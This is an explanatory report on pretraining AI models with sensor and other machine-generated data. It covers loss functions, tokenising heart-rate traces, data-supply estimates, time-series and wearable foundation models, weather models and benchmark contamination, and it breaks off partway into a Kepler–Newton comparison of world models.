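# How training on machine-generated sensor data could shape what AI models know and value

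## What is machine-generated sensor data, and how is a model pretrained on it?

Sensor data consists of measurements that a device records automatically, such as the temperature at a weather station, the acceleration of a phone, the pulse under a smartwatch, or the frames from a security camera. Machines produce enormous amounts of it, and people look at very little. The leading AI models instead learned first from text that people wrote for other people to read. Text mixes facts with opinions about them, including who behaved badly, what a thing was worth, and why people acted as they did, while a sensor reading contains no opinions. If sensor readings made up more of a model's early training, the model might learn things about the physical world that nobody has written down, but it might have less evidence of what people care about.

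How far either would happen is mostly a matter of inference for now, because no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a frontier-scale model mainly on sensor data and then tests its values. The training method is better understood, and it works much the same way on heartbeat recordings as on text.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, starts with a network whose internal numbers (its weights) are random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which in English are usually words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula scores how well those probabilities fit the real sequence, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the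 weights so that the model would give that sequence a higher probability.

The score is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.25, the loss for the token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. Averaging over all the tokens in a text gives the cross-entropy loss, which also goes by the name log-perplexity:

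loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. With base-2 logarithms, the sum is the smallest number of bits that could store the text for someone who already has the model. Predicting well and compressing well are therefore the same task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the field's many techniques mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

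The x's in the formula can be pixels or vibrations as well as words, so the same pretraining method can be applied to sensor data.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. Developers show the model example answers, reward it for answers that people rate highly, or reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. That works reasonably well for facts, but it is harder to say where a model's values come from, since both stages usually involve human language.

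### Four kinds of machine data

Machine-to-machine data is a wider category than sensor data. It covers the signals, logs and messages that machines produce for other machines, and it includes the output of AI models. The two categories overlap (a thermostat reading sent to a boiler belongs to both), so sorting the data by source is more useful. Sources differ a lot in how much their data reflects human life.

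Measurements of nature come from weather stations, seismometers, telescopes and gene sequencers. People decide what to measure and where to put the instrument, but otherwise they hardly appear in the data.

Measurements of people come largely from phones and wearables. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four types of wearable sensor: physiological sensors that track the heart or skin conductance, motion sensors, context sensors such as Bluetooth and microphones, and satellite positioning. These sensors record what people do, mostly without any commentary on it, though microphones can pick up speech.

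Logs of automated equipment include a pump's vibration readings, a heating controller's commands and the error codes that servers exchange. These logs reflect human aims, but in very little detail. For example, a heating log records somebody's preference only as a number, the target temperature.

The output of AI models differs from other machine-generated data because much of it is text, which carries human concepts at second hand. The updated version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day.

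The first three kinds differ from language in ways that affect training. Baris, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models for CPS-IoT*, point out that sensor readings are samples of a continuous physical signal, whereas language is an ordered sequence of symbols. Unlike typed words, the recorded values depend on the sampling rate, rounding and amplification, and on the device's position and orientation. A footstep, for example, produces different numbers at the wrist and at the ankle. Cai and colleagues also list noise, gaps where a sensor was off, and the difficulty people have in interpreting raw streams.

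That last difficulty makes labelling expensive, which is a large part of why pretraining appeals to engineers in this field. According to *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025), developers pretrain on large volumes of unlabelled readings from many devices and environments, and need labels only for a later, much smaller stage.

### One hour of heart rate

For example, a woman might wear a smartwatch between eight and nine in the morning. The numbers below are illustrative, and all of them vary across real systems.

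The watch shines a light into her wrist and measures how much comes back, 50 times a second. Over the hour that makes 180,000 samples, or about 360 kilobytes at two bytes each. Software in the watch finds the pulses in this signal and computes one heart-rate figure every ten seconds, or 360 for the hour. Cai and colleagues call the original samples low-level data and the computed figures high-level data. The computed figures are easier to interpret, but they omit the shape of each pulse and most signs of an irregular beat.

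Different sensors report in different units and ranges, so developers next put the readings on a common scale. Suppose the wearer's average heart rate over the past month is 80 beats a minute, with a standard deviation of 16. Subtracting 80 and dividing by 16 turns a reading of 72 into −0.5 and a reading of 112 into 2.0. This helps the network learn from many people at once, but it removes each person's usual level. An athlete with a resting heart rate of 50 and a nervous person with a resting heart rate of 90 can now have identical traces, unless the developers supply that level separately.

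The next step is to divide the series into units. One option is to group every six consecutive readings into a patch, so that the hour becomes 60 one-minute patches, and feed each patch to the network as a single item. The other is to turn the readings into discrete tokens by dividing the scaled range from −4 to 4 into 256 equal bins, each half a beat per minute wide, and replacing each reading with its bin number. Her reading of 112 falls into bin 192 (counting from zero). The bins cover 16 to 144 beats a minute, so a sprint at 170 would land in the same top bin as a jog at 144. A designer who expected runners would choose a wider range.

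Two training tasks are common. In masked reconstruction, developers hide part of the series and the model fills it in. LIMU-BERT, a model for motion sensors, learns this way. Suppose the developers hide half of the 60 patches, and one hidden minute contains the readings 96, 104, 112, 112, 120 and 120. The model predicts 96, 104, 104, 112, 112 and 120. Two predictions are off by eight beats, or 0.5 on the common scale. Squaring the errors and averaging over the six readings gives a loss of about 0.083. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over millions of hidden minutes.

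In next-step prediction, the model is given the data up to a certain moment and assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins for the next reading. If it gave the correct bin a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. This is the same loss as in the chocolate sentence. A model that had learned nothing and gave every bin equal probability would have a loss of 5.55. The model lowers its loss by learning regularities that help it predict the next reading, such as how quickly heart rate settles after effort, or that this particular person's heart rate tends to jump at ten past eight on weekdays.

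Suppose she writes in her diary that evening, "I ran for the train because I had promised my sister I would not be late again, and I missed it anyway." That is 22 words, or about 28 tokens at the usual rate of 0.8 words per token, compared with 360 for the trace.

The trace stays near 72 until 8:11, climbs to 128 by 8:14 and drifts back down by 8:25. At 8:40 it rises again, to 95, and stays there for four minutes. Her diary doesn't include these times or how hard she ran. It also leaves out the second rise, which she may never have noticed. The trace contains nothing about the train or her sister, and it would look much the same if she had run for a different reason.

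More sensors would narrow that down. An accelerometer would show running, satellite positioning would put her at the station, and the railway's logs would show the doors closing at 8:14. A model with all of these could form a good picture of what happened, and could probably learn that people hurry near stations just before departures. But the data still wouldn't contain the promise, or the idea that breaking it was a small wrong, which the diary conveys with "again" and "anyway". Whether she ran from a sense of duty or because it was raining makes no difference to predicting that hour's readings, so the loss doesn't train the model to tell the two apart. Over many people and many months, the reasons might leave some statistical trace in behaviour, but a model would have to infer them, whereas the diary states them.

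### Why developers consider it

The usual argument for training on sensor data starts from a scarcity of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of that is junk, and Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the stock at around 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use. At the time of the estimate, the largest published training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

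Good figures for sensor data are harder to find. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), by the chief executive of the market research firm IDC, gives the firm's estimate for all data as 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Only a tenth of that is original. For connected devices alone, *Video surveillance and industrial AI will drive 80ZB of data* (Blackman, 2019) reported an IDC forecast of 41.6 billion devices generating 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, with video surveillance as the largest source in the longer run. The device count now looks far too high. *State of Enterprise IoT* (IoT Analytics, 2026) gives 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, though the two firms may not count the same things. The 79.4 zettabytes is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

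The table converts these to common units where possible, at four bytes per token of text. The heart-rate row is calculated from the example above, for a hypothetical hundred million people who wear their watches all the time.

| Source | Trillion tokens | Petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web (stock, 2024) | 510 | 2 |
| Text on the whole web, including closed platforms (stock, 2024) | 3,100 | 12 |
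| Words from OpenAI's models (per year, 2024 rate) | 46 | 0.2 |
| Heart rate from 100 million watches (per year, illustrative) | 315 | 315 |
| Connected devices (2019 forecast for the year 2025) | no agreed conversion | 79 million |
| All data generated (2025) | no agreed conversion | 218 million |

There is far more sensor data than text, but nobody seems to know how much of it is worth learning from. The world generates as much original data in three seconds as there is text on the indexed web. Byte counts greatly overstate how much a model can learn from sensors, though. In the heart-rate example, it took a thousand bytes of raw signal to make one token, and most of the tokens from a sleeping wearer are nearly identical, so a model that predicts them easily has almost nothing left to learn from them. Footage of an empty corridor has even less to teach. When Villalobos and colleagues converted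 the web's video and images into an equivalent amount of text, they got only 1,350 trillion tokens for video and 300 trillion for images, and concluded that neither was large enough to prevent a data shortage. They were more hopeful about the volume of other sources, such as genomics, but said it was unclear how much these would help a language model.

Another reason to train on sensor data is that models will probably need to learn from sensory observation or real experiments to surpass what humans already know about the physical world, as Villalobos and colleagues suggest. People who run hospitals, factories and vehicles also want models trained on this data. Wei and colleagues note that language models have rarely trained on sensor data and may struggle to interpret some real-world signals, which matters when the signal comes from a patient or a car.

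The scarcity argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models (models fresh from pretraining) on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2 percent a year, and now grows by about 17 percent. Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

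The size of the jump should be treated with caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, partway through the series. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The test covers code, so it doesn't directly measure how well the models predict a diary. The curve also can't separate the effect of better data from that of more computing power or better algorithms. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have already run out of useful things to train on.

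Not all progress comes from pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the products improved a great deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the contribution of everything else, using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equally good base-model perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best public-weight models overall (95 percent interval 35 to 75). A developer who turns to sensor data in the next few years will more likely do so to gain physical knowledge, or to build a product that needs it, than out of a desperate need for tokens.

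### Three ways to use it

How sensor data affects a model's values should depend heavily on whether the model is also trained on human text and, if so, on which came first. There are three cases to distinguish.

In the first case, the model trains on sensor data alone. Such models exist at modest scale, including LIMU-BERT and Amazon's Chronos, which forecasts time series (values ordered in time). They have no language, so they cannot go through post-training as chatbots do. Baris and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a small extra stage that learns from labelled examples to turn the model's internal numbers into an answer such as "walking" or "asleep". Human judgement can still have some influence on these models, though nobody tells them anything in words. For example, one wearable model that Cai and colleagues discuss takes as its input 27 measures that experts chose.

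In the second case, one network trains on sensor data and text together from the start and learns to predict both. A heart recording might appear next to the cardiologist's report on it. The result depends heavily on the proportion of sensor data, which could be anywhere from one percent to 99 percent of the corpus. Matched pairs are also scarcer than either sensor data or text alone. Among the datasets that Cai and colleagues tabulate, a large clinical collection of heart recordings with reports covers 45,000 people, and one that pairs motion and sound with written captions covers 923.

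In the third case, a developer adds sensor data to a model already trained on text. The simplest method is to put the readings in the prompt as digits, which changes no weights and hardly counts as training. A more involved method is to train an adapter, a small network that translates sensor signals into the internal numbers the language model already uses for words. Baris and colleagues report that adapters perform better than typed digits but take more design work and fine-tuning. A developer can also go further and continue training the whole model on the new data. Many robot controllers are built in roughly this way, starting from a model trained on web images and captions.

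The third case is the most likely for frontier models, because a developer who has paid for a text-trained model has little reason to discard it. It should also affect the model's values the least, since the model learned from human text first and later training on sensor readings would have to overwrite what it learned.

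## What can models trained on sensor readings do today?

Several kinds of models already train on measurements alone. Some forecast almost any series of numbers, some estimate a person's health from watch readings, and some predict the weather. They beat older, simpler statistical methods on most tests, though often by a modest margin, and they sometimes lose. It is less clear how general their knowledge is, because part of their advantage seems to come from training on the same kinds of data that the tests use.

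### Forecasting a series the model has never seen

Forecasters traditionally fit a separate formula to each series. A time-series foundation model is pretrained once on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without changing its weights. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

Suppose a hospital has twelve weeks of hourly electricity readings and wants a forecast for the next two days. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's current model would handle this. The model rescales the 2,016 readings, cuts them into patches as in the heart-rate example, and adds blank patches for the next 48 hours. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) then passes information between the patches and fills in all the blanks at once. If the hospital also supplies outdoor temperatures, another set of layers passes information between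 the two series at each moment. The model can then infer from those twelve weeks that demand rises on hot days, and if it also gets a weather forecast, it can apply that pattern to the next two days.

The original Chronos sorted readings into bins and predicted the next bin. Chronos-2 predicts quantiles instead. The 90 percent quantile for noon tomorrow is a level that demand should stay below nine times out of ten. For a true value y and a predicted quantile q at level τ, the training loss (called the pinball loss) is:

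loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

If the predicted 90 percent quantile is 500 kilowatts and demand is 520, the loss is 0.9 × 20, or 18. If demand is 480, the loss is 0.1 × 20, or 2. A guess that is too low produces nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when demand exceeds the predicted level one time in ten. A model that predicts several quantiles gives a range of likely outcomes as well as a single best guess.

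### Three families and their rivals

The main model families now use broadly similar networks and differ more in their training data. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced Google's latest model in August. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family from Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) lists the documented contents of Google's training data.

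| | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 | Toto 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Amazon | Google | Datadog |
| Parameters | 120 million | 330 million | 4 million to 2.5 billion |
| Real training data | Public series from many fields | A public pretraining collection, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends | Datadog's own server telemetry |
| Synthetic training data | Single series and groups of linked series | Yes, share undisclosed | 57.5 percent of the total |
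| Total volume | Not stated | More than 1 trillion time points | Up to 5.04 trillion time points |

Much of the data used to train these models isn't sensor data in the ordinary sense. Page views and search trends record what people pay attention to. Datadog's telemetry consists of processor load, memory use, error rates and similar signals. All three models also train on synthetic series, which a program generates by combining random trends, cycles and jumps.

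Toto 2.0 is the most useful of the three for judging how far knowledge transfers, because its base models never train on public forecasting data. Khwaja and colleagues tested them on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks from fields such as energy, retail, weather and finance. The largest had the best average rank of any foundation model, 20.3 against 23.5 for Chronos-2. Training on data from servers and artificial curves evidently helps a model forecast shop sales, most likely because it learns common shapes, such as how a weekly cycle looks on a rising trend. But the test was not fully independent, because Datadog's researchers chose their mix of training data by checking small models against GIFT-Eval's validation data.

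Toto also improves with size. Each of the five versions ranks above the next smaller one on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, although on another, TIME, the 313-million-parameter version did slightly better than the billion-parameter one. Jain and Sen report that Google's TimesFM-3 has since overtaken Toto and ranks first among pretrained models on both benchmarks and a third, fev-bench.

Rankings among pretrained models don't show how much pretraining adds over simpler methods. The usual measure of that is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's average error by the average error a naive rule would have made on the series' past. The naive rule repeats the last value or, for seasonal data, the value from one day, week or year before. Classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which fit a handful of numbers to each series, fall between the naive rule and foundation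 models in complexity.

On fev-bench's 100 tasks, Chronos-2 improved on the naive rule by 11.8 percentage points more than CatBoost did, the best of the methods that need separate fitting for each task. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark whose ten datasets keep receiving new observations, pretrained models also beat the statistical ones overall, though an older version of Toto did worse than its peers.

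Ebrahim and El-Kotory found a much closer contest between foundation models and classical methods. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known formulas, so that the series could not have been in any model's training data, and asked for forecasts 12 steps ahead. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while each classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one. The classical methods did worst on series with only two seasonal cycles of history, which is too little to estimate a seasonal pattern. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series generated by a seasonal ARIMA formula. This is unsurprising, since ARIMA is designed for such series, but it suggests that pretraining helps most when a series is too short to learn from. The four other foundation models in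 the study did not stay this close to the best method in every scenario, and neither did TimesFM-3 at 25 to 48 steps ahead. At this longer horizon, all three foundation models that ran wrongly predicted a decline after a growth curve had levelled off.

Models trained on sensor readings also do poorly on some simpler tests. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai and an earlier version of Toto on series that a person could continue by eye. All three underestimated exponential growth, and their forecasts tended to drift back toward the historical average. They also made poor use of leading indicators. In one test, the researchers supplied a second series that was an exact copy of the first but ran ahead in time, so it contained the values to be forecast. With this copy, Chronos-2's error on random series fell only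 from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a naive forecast.

A test on a real river gave a similar result. Two gauges on the Delaware stand 100 miles apart, and changes in water level take roughly 14 hours to travel between them. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues added the upstream readings to forecasts of the downstream level, a linear model with 840 parameters cut its error by 24 percent, from a MASE of 8.82 to 6.69. Chronos-2 cut its error by only 6 percent, from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 was much more accurate with the downstream history alone, but it made little use of the upstream readings, and the two models ended up almost level. So even before asking whether Chronos-2 has learned causes, one can doubt that it uses the most informative correlations in its input.

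Ansari and colleagues did find that linking series clearly helped on fev-bench, adding 4.1 percentage points of improvement over the naive rule. The two results are compatible because many practical forecasts include information about the future, such as a planned promotion, whereas the river test provides only past readings from somewhere else. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also found that extra training on leading indicators alone improved Chronos-2's use of them, so its architecture doesn't rule out the skill. Training on all their tests together helped little, which they take as a sign of an architectural bottleneck, though they acknowledge that longer training might fix it.

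### Reading health from a watch

Wearable models are used mostly to describe a person's current state, and less to forecast. The model encodes a day or a week of readings as a set of internal numbers, called a representation. A small classifier, trained on data from people with known diagnoses, then uses the representation to estimate whether, for example, the wearer has high blood pressure.

The largest such effort is Google's SensorFM. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining it on minute-by-minute readings from five million people and five kinds of sensor. The paper gives the total as both more than a trillion minutes and two billion hours, but two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes. The model learned to reconstruct masked parts of the readings. Researchers then tested it on data from 13,985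 other people, using 35 tasks that covered heart and metabolic health, sleep, mental health, lifestyle and demographics.

With a linear classifier on top, SensorFM beat models built on hand-designed features in 34 of 35 tasks. Demographic facts alone were harder to beat. SensorFM outperformed a model that used only those facts, with no sensor data, in 24 of 30 comparisons. Demographics predict several of the heart-risk scores well simply because the formulas for those scores include them. Still, any claim that a watch can predict heart disease should be judged against how well age alone predicts it. Adding demographic facts helped the largest SensorFM less than it helped smaller versions, which suggests that the largest model had already inferred some of them from the readings.

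Larger models and more data improved results on nearly every task. Narayanswamy and colleagues varied the model from 100,000 to 100 million parameters and the data from two million to two billion hours. The largest model's reconstruction loss was 31 percent lower than the smallest model's. Its AUC on yes-or-no tasks was higher by 0.09 on average. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On tasks with a numerical answer, the correlation between predicted and true values rose by 0.21. The gains were largest when data and model size grew together, and in that comparison the largest model did best on 33 of the 35 tasks.

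In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a model on hourly summaries from about 162,000 people, 2.5 billion hours in all. The inputs are the 27 expert-chosen measures described earlier, including step count, resting heart rate, walking speed and estimated fitness. Unlike Google's training task, Apple's shows the model two one-week samples from the same person, with some of the data removed, and rewards it for giving them similar representations and giving other people's weeks different ones. Masked reconstruction had done poorly in early experiments, and the researchers suspected that it put too much weight on the measures with the most data. Estimated fitness, for example, may be recorded only occasionally but is very informative about health.

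Across 57 health tasks, the Apple model did best on those that depend most on behaviour, such as predicting sleep. It did better still when combined with a separate model of the raw pulse signal, so hourly summaries and raw signals evidently contain different information.

Both companies' datasets are private. *Inertia-1* (Xu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is a more open comparison of ten training methods, using 18.2 million hours of motion data from more than 115,000 people and 15 datasets. The researchers trained over a thousand models and tested three kinds of task: recognising activities such as walking, predicting disease, and detecting freezing of gait, a Parkinson's symptom in which a person briefly cannot step forward. No method was best at everything. Adding more varied data brought steadier gains than making the model larger, and keeping all three axes of motion worked better than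 reducing them to one overall magnitude, as many large health studies do when they release their data.

The evidence is weakest on whether scaling holds across different devices. Cai and colleagues pointed out in spring 2026 that demonstrations of scaling had mostly used the same hardware in the same position on the body, and warned that differences between devices might cause more problems at larger scale. *Inertia-1* partly addresses this. For its main comparison, Xu and colleagues pretrained all the models on data from wrist sensors, then tested them on data from other parts of the body. On a dataset from the arm, chest and ankle, the best pretrained method reached an AUC of 0.98, against 0.94 for the best network trained from scratch. For freezing of gait, with sensors on the hip, leg and ankle, the figures were 0.95 and 0.88.

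These comparisons slightly favour pretraining because they set the best of several pretrained methods against the best of only two others. The results also vary between datasets. On one large wrist dataset, which should have been the easiest case for pretraining, no pretrained method beat the best network trained from scratch. On another gait dataset, most pretrained methods did clearly worse than that network. So representations learned at the wrist can be useful at the ankle, at least after a classifier has been trained on labelled examples from the ankle. But this doesn't show that the steady improvement Google found would continue on a mixture of brands and positions. Neither Google's results nor Apple's settle that question, because Google's headline curve averages over its whole pool of data and Apple's participants all used Apple devices.

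### Weather, the strongest success

Learning from measurements has gone furthest in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Science* in 2023, predicts the global weather ten days ahead in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90 percent of 1,380 test measures. That forecast is the product of decades of work by meteorologists. A year later, DeepMind's GenCast, which produces a range of possible outcomes, beat ECMWF's ensemble of forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics model since early 2025.

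The weather models did not learn from raw instruments, however. GraphCast and GenCast trained on ERA5, a reanalysis. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics model has checked and completed the observations. Weather stations are sparse, especially over oceans, and a satellite measures radiation, from which someone has to work out the temperature. ECMWF therefore starts from a short physics-based forecast and corrects it toward whatever observations exist. For a single temperature at a single place, the correction looks like this:

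best estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

σ_f is the typical error of the forecast and σ_o is that of the instrument. Suppose the forecast is 14 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 16 with a typical error of 0.5. K is then 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, and the best estimate is 15.6 degrees. Where there is no thermometer, the estimate comes from the physics model and nearby observations. The real procedure does this for millions of values at once and rejects readings that look faulty.

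The ERA5 reanalysis is a complete grid that roughly obeys the equations of fluid motion. A network that learns to predict its next step is learning from the physics that people wrote into the reanalysis, as well as from thermometers and satellites. Most other fields have nothing comparable. No agreed set of equations could fill in a person's missing heart rate, let alone their reasons for running. The success of weather models therefore doesn't show what raw sensor streams would teach a model about everything else.

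The physics model may not be necessary. In 2024 ECMWF researchers presented GraphDOP, which trains only on observations, with no reanalysis. They reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. This is stronger evidence that a model can learn how the atmosphere behaves from instrument readings alone. But the result is early, covers a shorter forecast range, and comes from a field where instruments are unusually dense and well calibrated.

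### Memory, familiarity and general knowledge

A high score on a public benchmark could mean that a model has learned something general about how series behave, or that its training data included the test data or something very close to it. This overlap, called contamination, is hard to avoid because developers collect training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a count by other researchers of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6 percent of those datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

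In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured the effect with American rain gauges. The training files of the original Chronos include some gauges, which the researchers confirmed value by value, but not others from the same network and years. If Chronos had memorised its training data, it should forecast the included gauges better, but it forecast them slightly worse at all four model sizes. Five models from other families, whose published training sources don't include these gauges, also forecast them worse than the others, so their rainfall seems to be harder to predict. After adjusting for this difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that the largest advantage from training on the gauges consistent with their data was about 5 percent of the loss, or just under 6 percent if neighbouring gauges are treated as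 a single unit.

To test how many exposures a model needs to memorise data, Yang and colleagues also added copies of rainfall records to a training set and trained six models further on it. Exact copies made a detectable difference after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but made none in Moirai even after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original pretraining included each day of the gauge records about once, and almost never included a complete test window. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain Chronos's scores on this data.

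TimesFM is more of a worry because it was the only family to show consistent effects from near-duplicates and from blends of a planted series with another one. It could therefore gain if it had trained on data from a neighbouring sensor that recorded the same storm. The rain-gauge comparison could also have missed an advantage smaller than 11.5 percent, and it covers only one variable and one model family.

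Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they have to test for contamination through the model's behaviour. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose training the model briefly on the suspect dataset. If the model has seen the data before, its loss should fall quickly while its weights barely move. They divide the proportional fall in loss by the distance the weights have moved, then compare the result with that of reference models that were never pretrained on time series, because an easy dataset also produces fast learning.

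The best version of the method did only slightly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 against 0.50. Li and colleagues also applied it to TIME, whose datasets appeared after the models they were auditing, and it correctly cleared 97 percent of cases. But they had set the threshold to avoid flagging clean datasets. If the method clears 97 percent of clean datasets and has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, it catches only about a quarter of the contaminated ones, so a clean result is weak evidence that a dataset is uncontaminated.

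A more direct remedy is to test on data from after a model's release. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested thirteen methods on observations from January 2026 onward. The table gives the average MASE in each group, where lower is better. "Best classical" is the best performer among the naive rule, automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a related method called Theta.

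| Data | Best classical | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.734 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.106 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.043 | 1.069 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.895 | 0.901 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.155 | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.390 | 2.418 |

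Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. Theta came first on electricity, but its lead was not statistically clear. No method beat the naive rule on exchange rates, as economists would expect. The weather and air-quality figures come from reanalysis-type products, which are smoother than station readings, so readings from a real sensor might be harder to forecast.

The pretrained models were also overconfident. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the true value 80 percent of the time. Averaged over the seven groups, Chronos-2's ranges contained it 72 percent of the time and TimesFM-3's 74 percent. Theta's ranges were too wide and contained it 89 percent of the time. Accurate ranges could matter more than a slightly better central forecast to someone deciding how much spare capacity a power grid needs.

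The advantage did not depend on how regular or noisy a series was, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi had expected it to. It was largest on Wikipedia page views, at 28 percent for the weekly series, and page views make up most of the training data that TimesFM's developers describe. To check whether page views simply suit all pretrained models, the researchers ranked the six pretrained models against one another on identical series. The TimesFM family ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos family on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. This suggests that TimesFM benefited from training on similar data, even though the test data itself was new. For example, a model trained on years of page views can learn how traffic to a celebrity's page changes after the celebrity dies, and that pattern still held in 2026.

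Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrongly state that every model in the study came out before January 2026. Google released TimesFM-3 at the end of August 2026. The error probably makes little difference, because the documented page views in TimesFM-3's training data stop in November 2023, and the older TimesFM-2.5, from September 2025, did almost as well on Wikipedia. The effect is modest, and the evidence for it comes from one model family and one matching domain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association and don't claim to have shown the mechanism.

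The rain-gauge study doesn't contradict this finding. Yang and colleagues compared gauges from the same country and years, so anything Chronos had learned about American rainfall in general would have helped equally with both sets. They ruled out a large benefit from memorising particular records, but Chronos could still have benefited from knowing the domain. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, since learning a domain is the purpose of pretraining.

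But the distinction matters for understanding what sensor data teaches a model. Toto's results suggest that some of what a model learns about curves from server data also applies to data from shops, while the Wikipedia results suggest that part of the advantage is limited to the domains a model trained on. A model pretrained mostly on heart rates and pump vibrations would probably know a lot about hearts and pumps but might do little better than a simple formula elsewhere. Benchmarks that hold out whole domains, as well as recent dates, would show how much of the advantage is general, but developers would first have to disclose what their models trained on.

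## Does predicting measurements well mean a model has learned their causes?

Predicting measurements well doesn't by itself show that a model has learned their causes. A model can forecast a series accurately by extending its past patterns, without representing what produces them. The usual question is whether the model contains a world model, meaning an internal model of how the state of the world changes, or only a rule that predicts the next reading. Ordinary forecasts rarely reveal which one a model has. The difference matters when conditions change, or when someone wants to know something other than the next reading.

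Planetary orbits make a good test case because the data is simple and physicists know the cause. Astronomers could also predict the orbits before they knew the cause. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This let him predict positions very well, but he had no correct account of why planets move this way. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained that the Sun pulls on each planet with a force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

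### One orbit, two explanations

Suppose Earth's orbit is a circle, with distance measured in astronomical units (the distance from Earth to the Sun) and time in years. Earth is now at (1, 0), and a hundredth of a year ago it was at (0.99803, −0.06279). Where will it be a hundredth of a year from now?

Kepler's method continues the curve. Earth covers 3.6 degrees of the circle in that time, so it will be at (0.99803, 0.06279).

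Newton's method uses the last two positions and the Sun's pull:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

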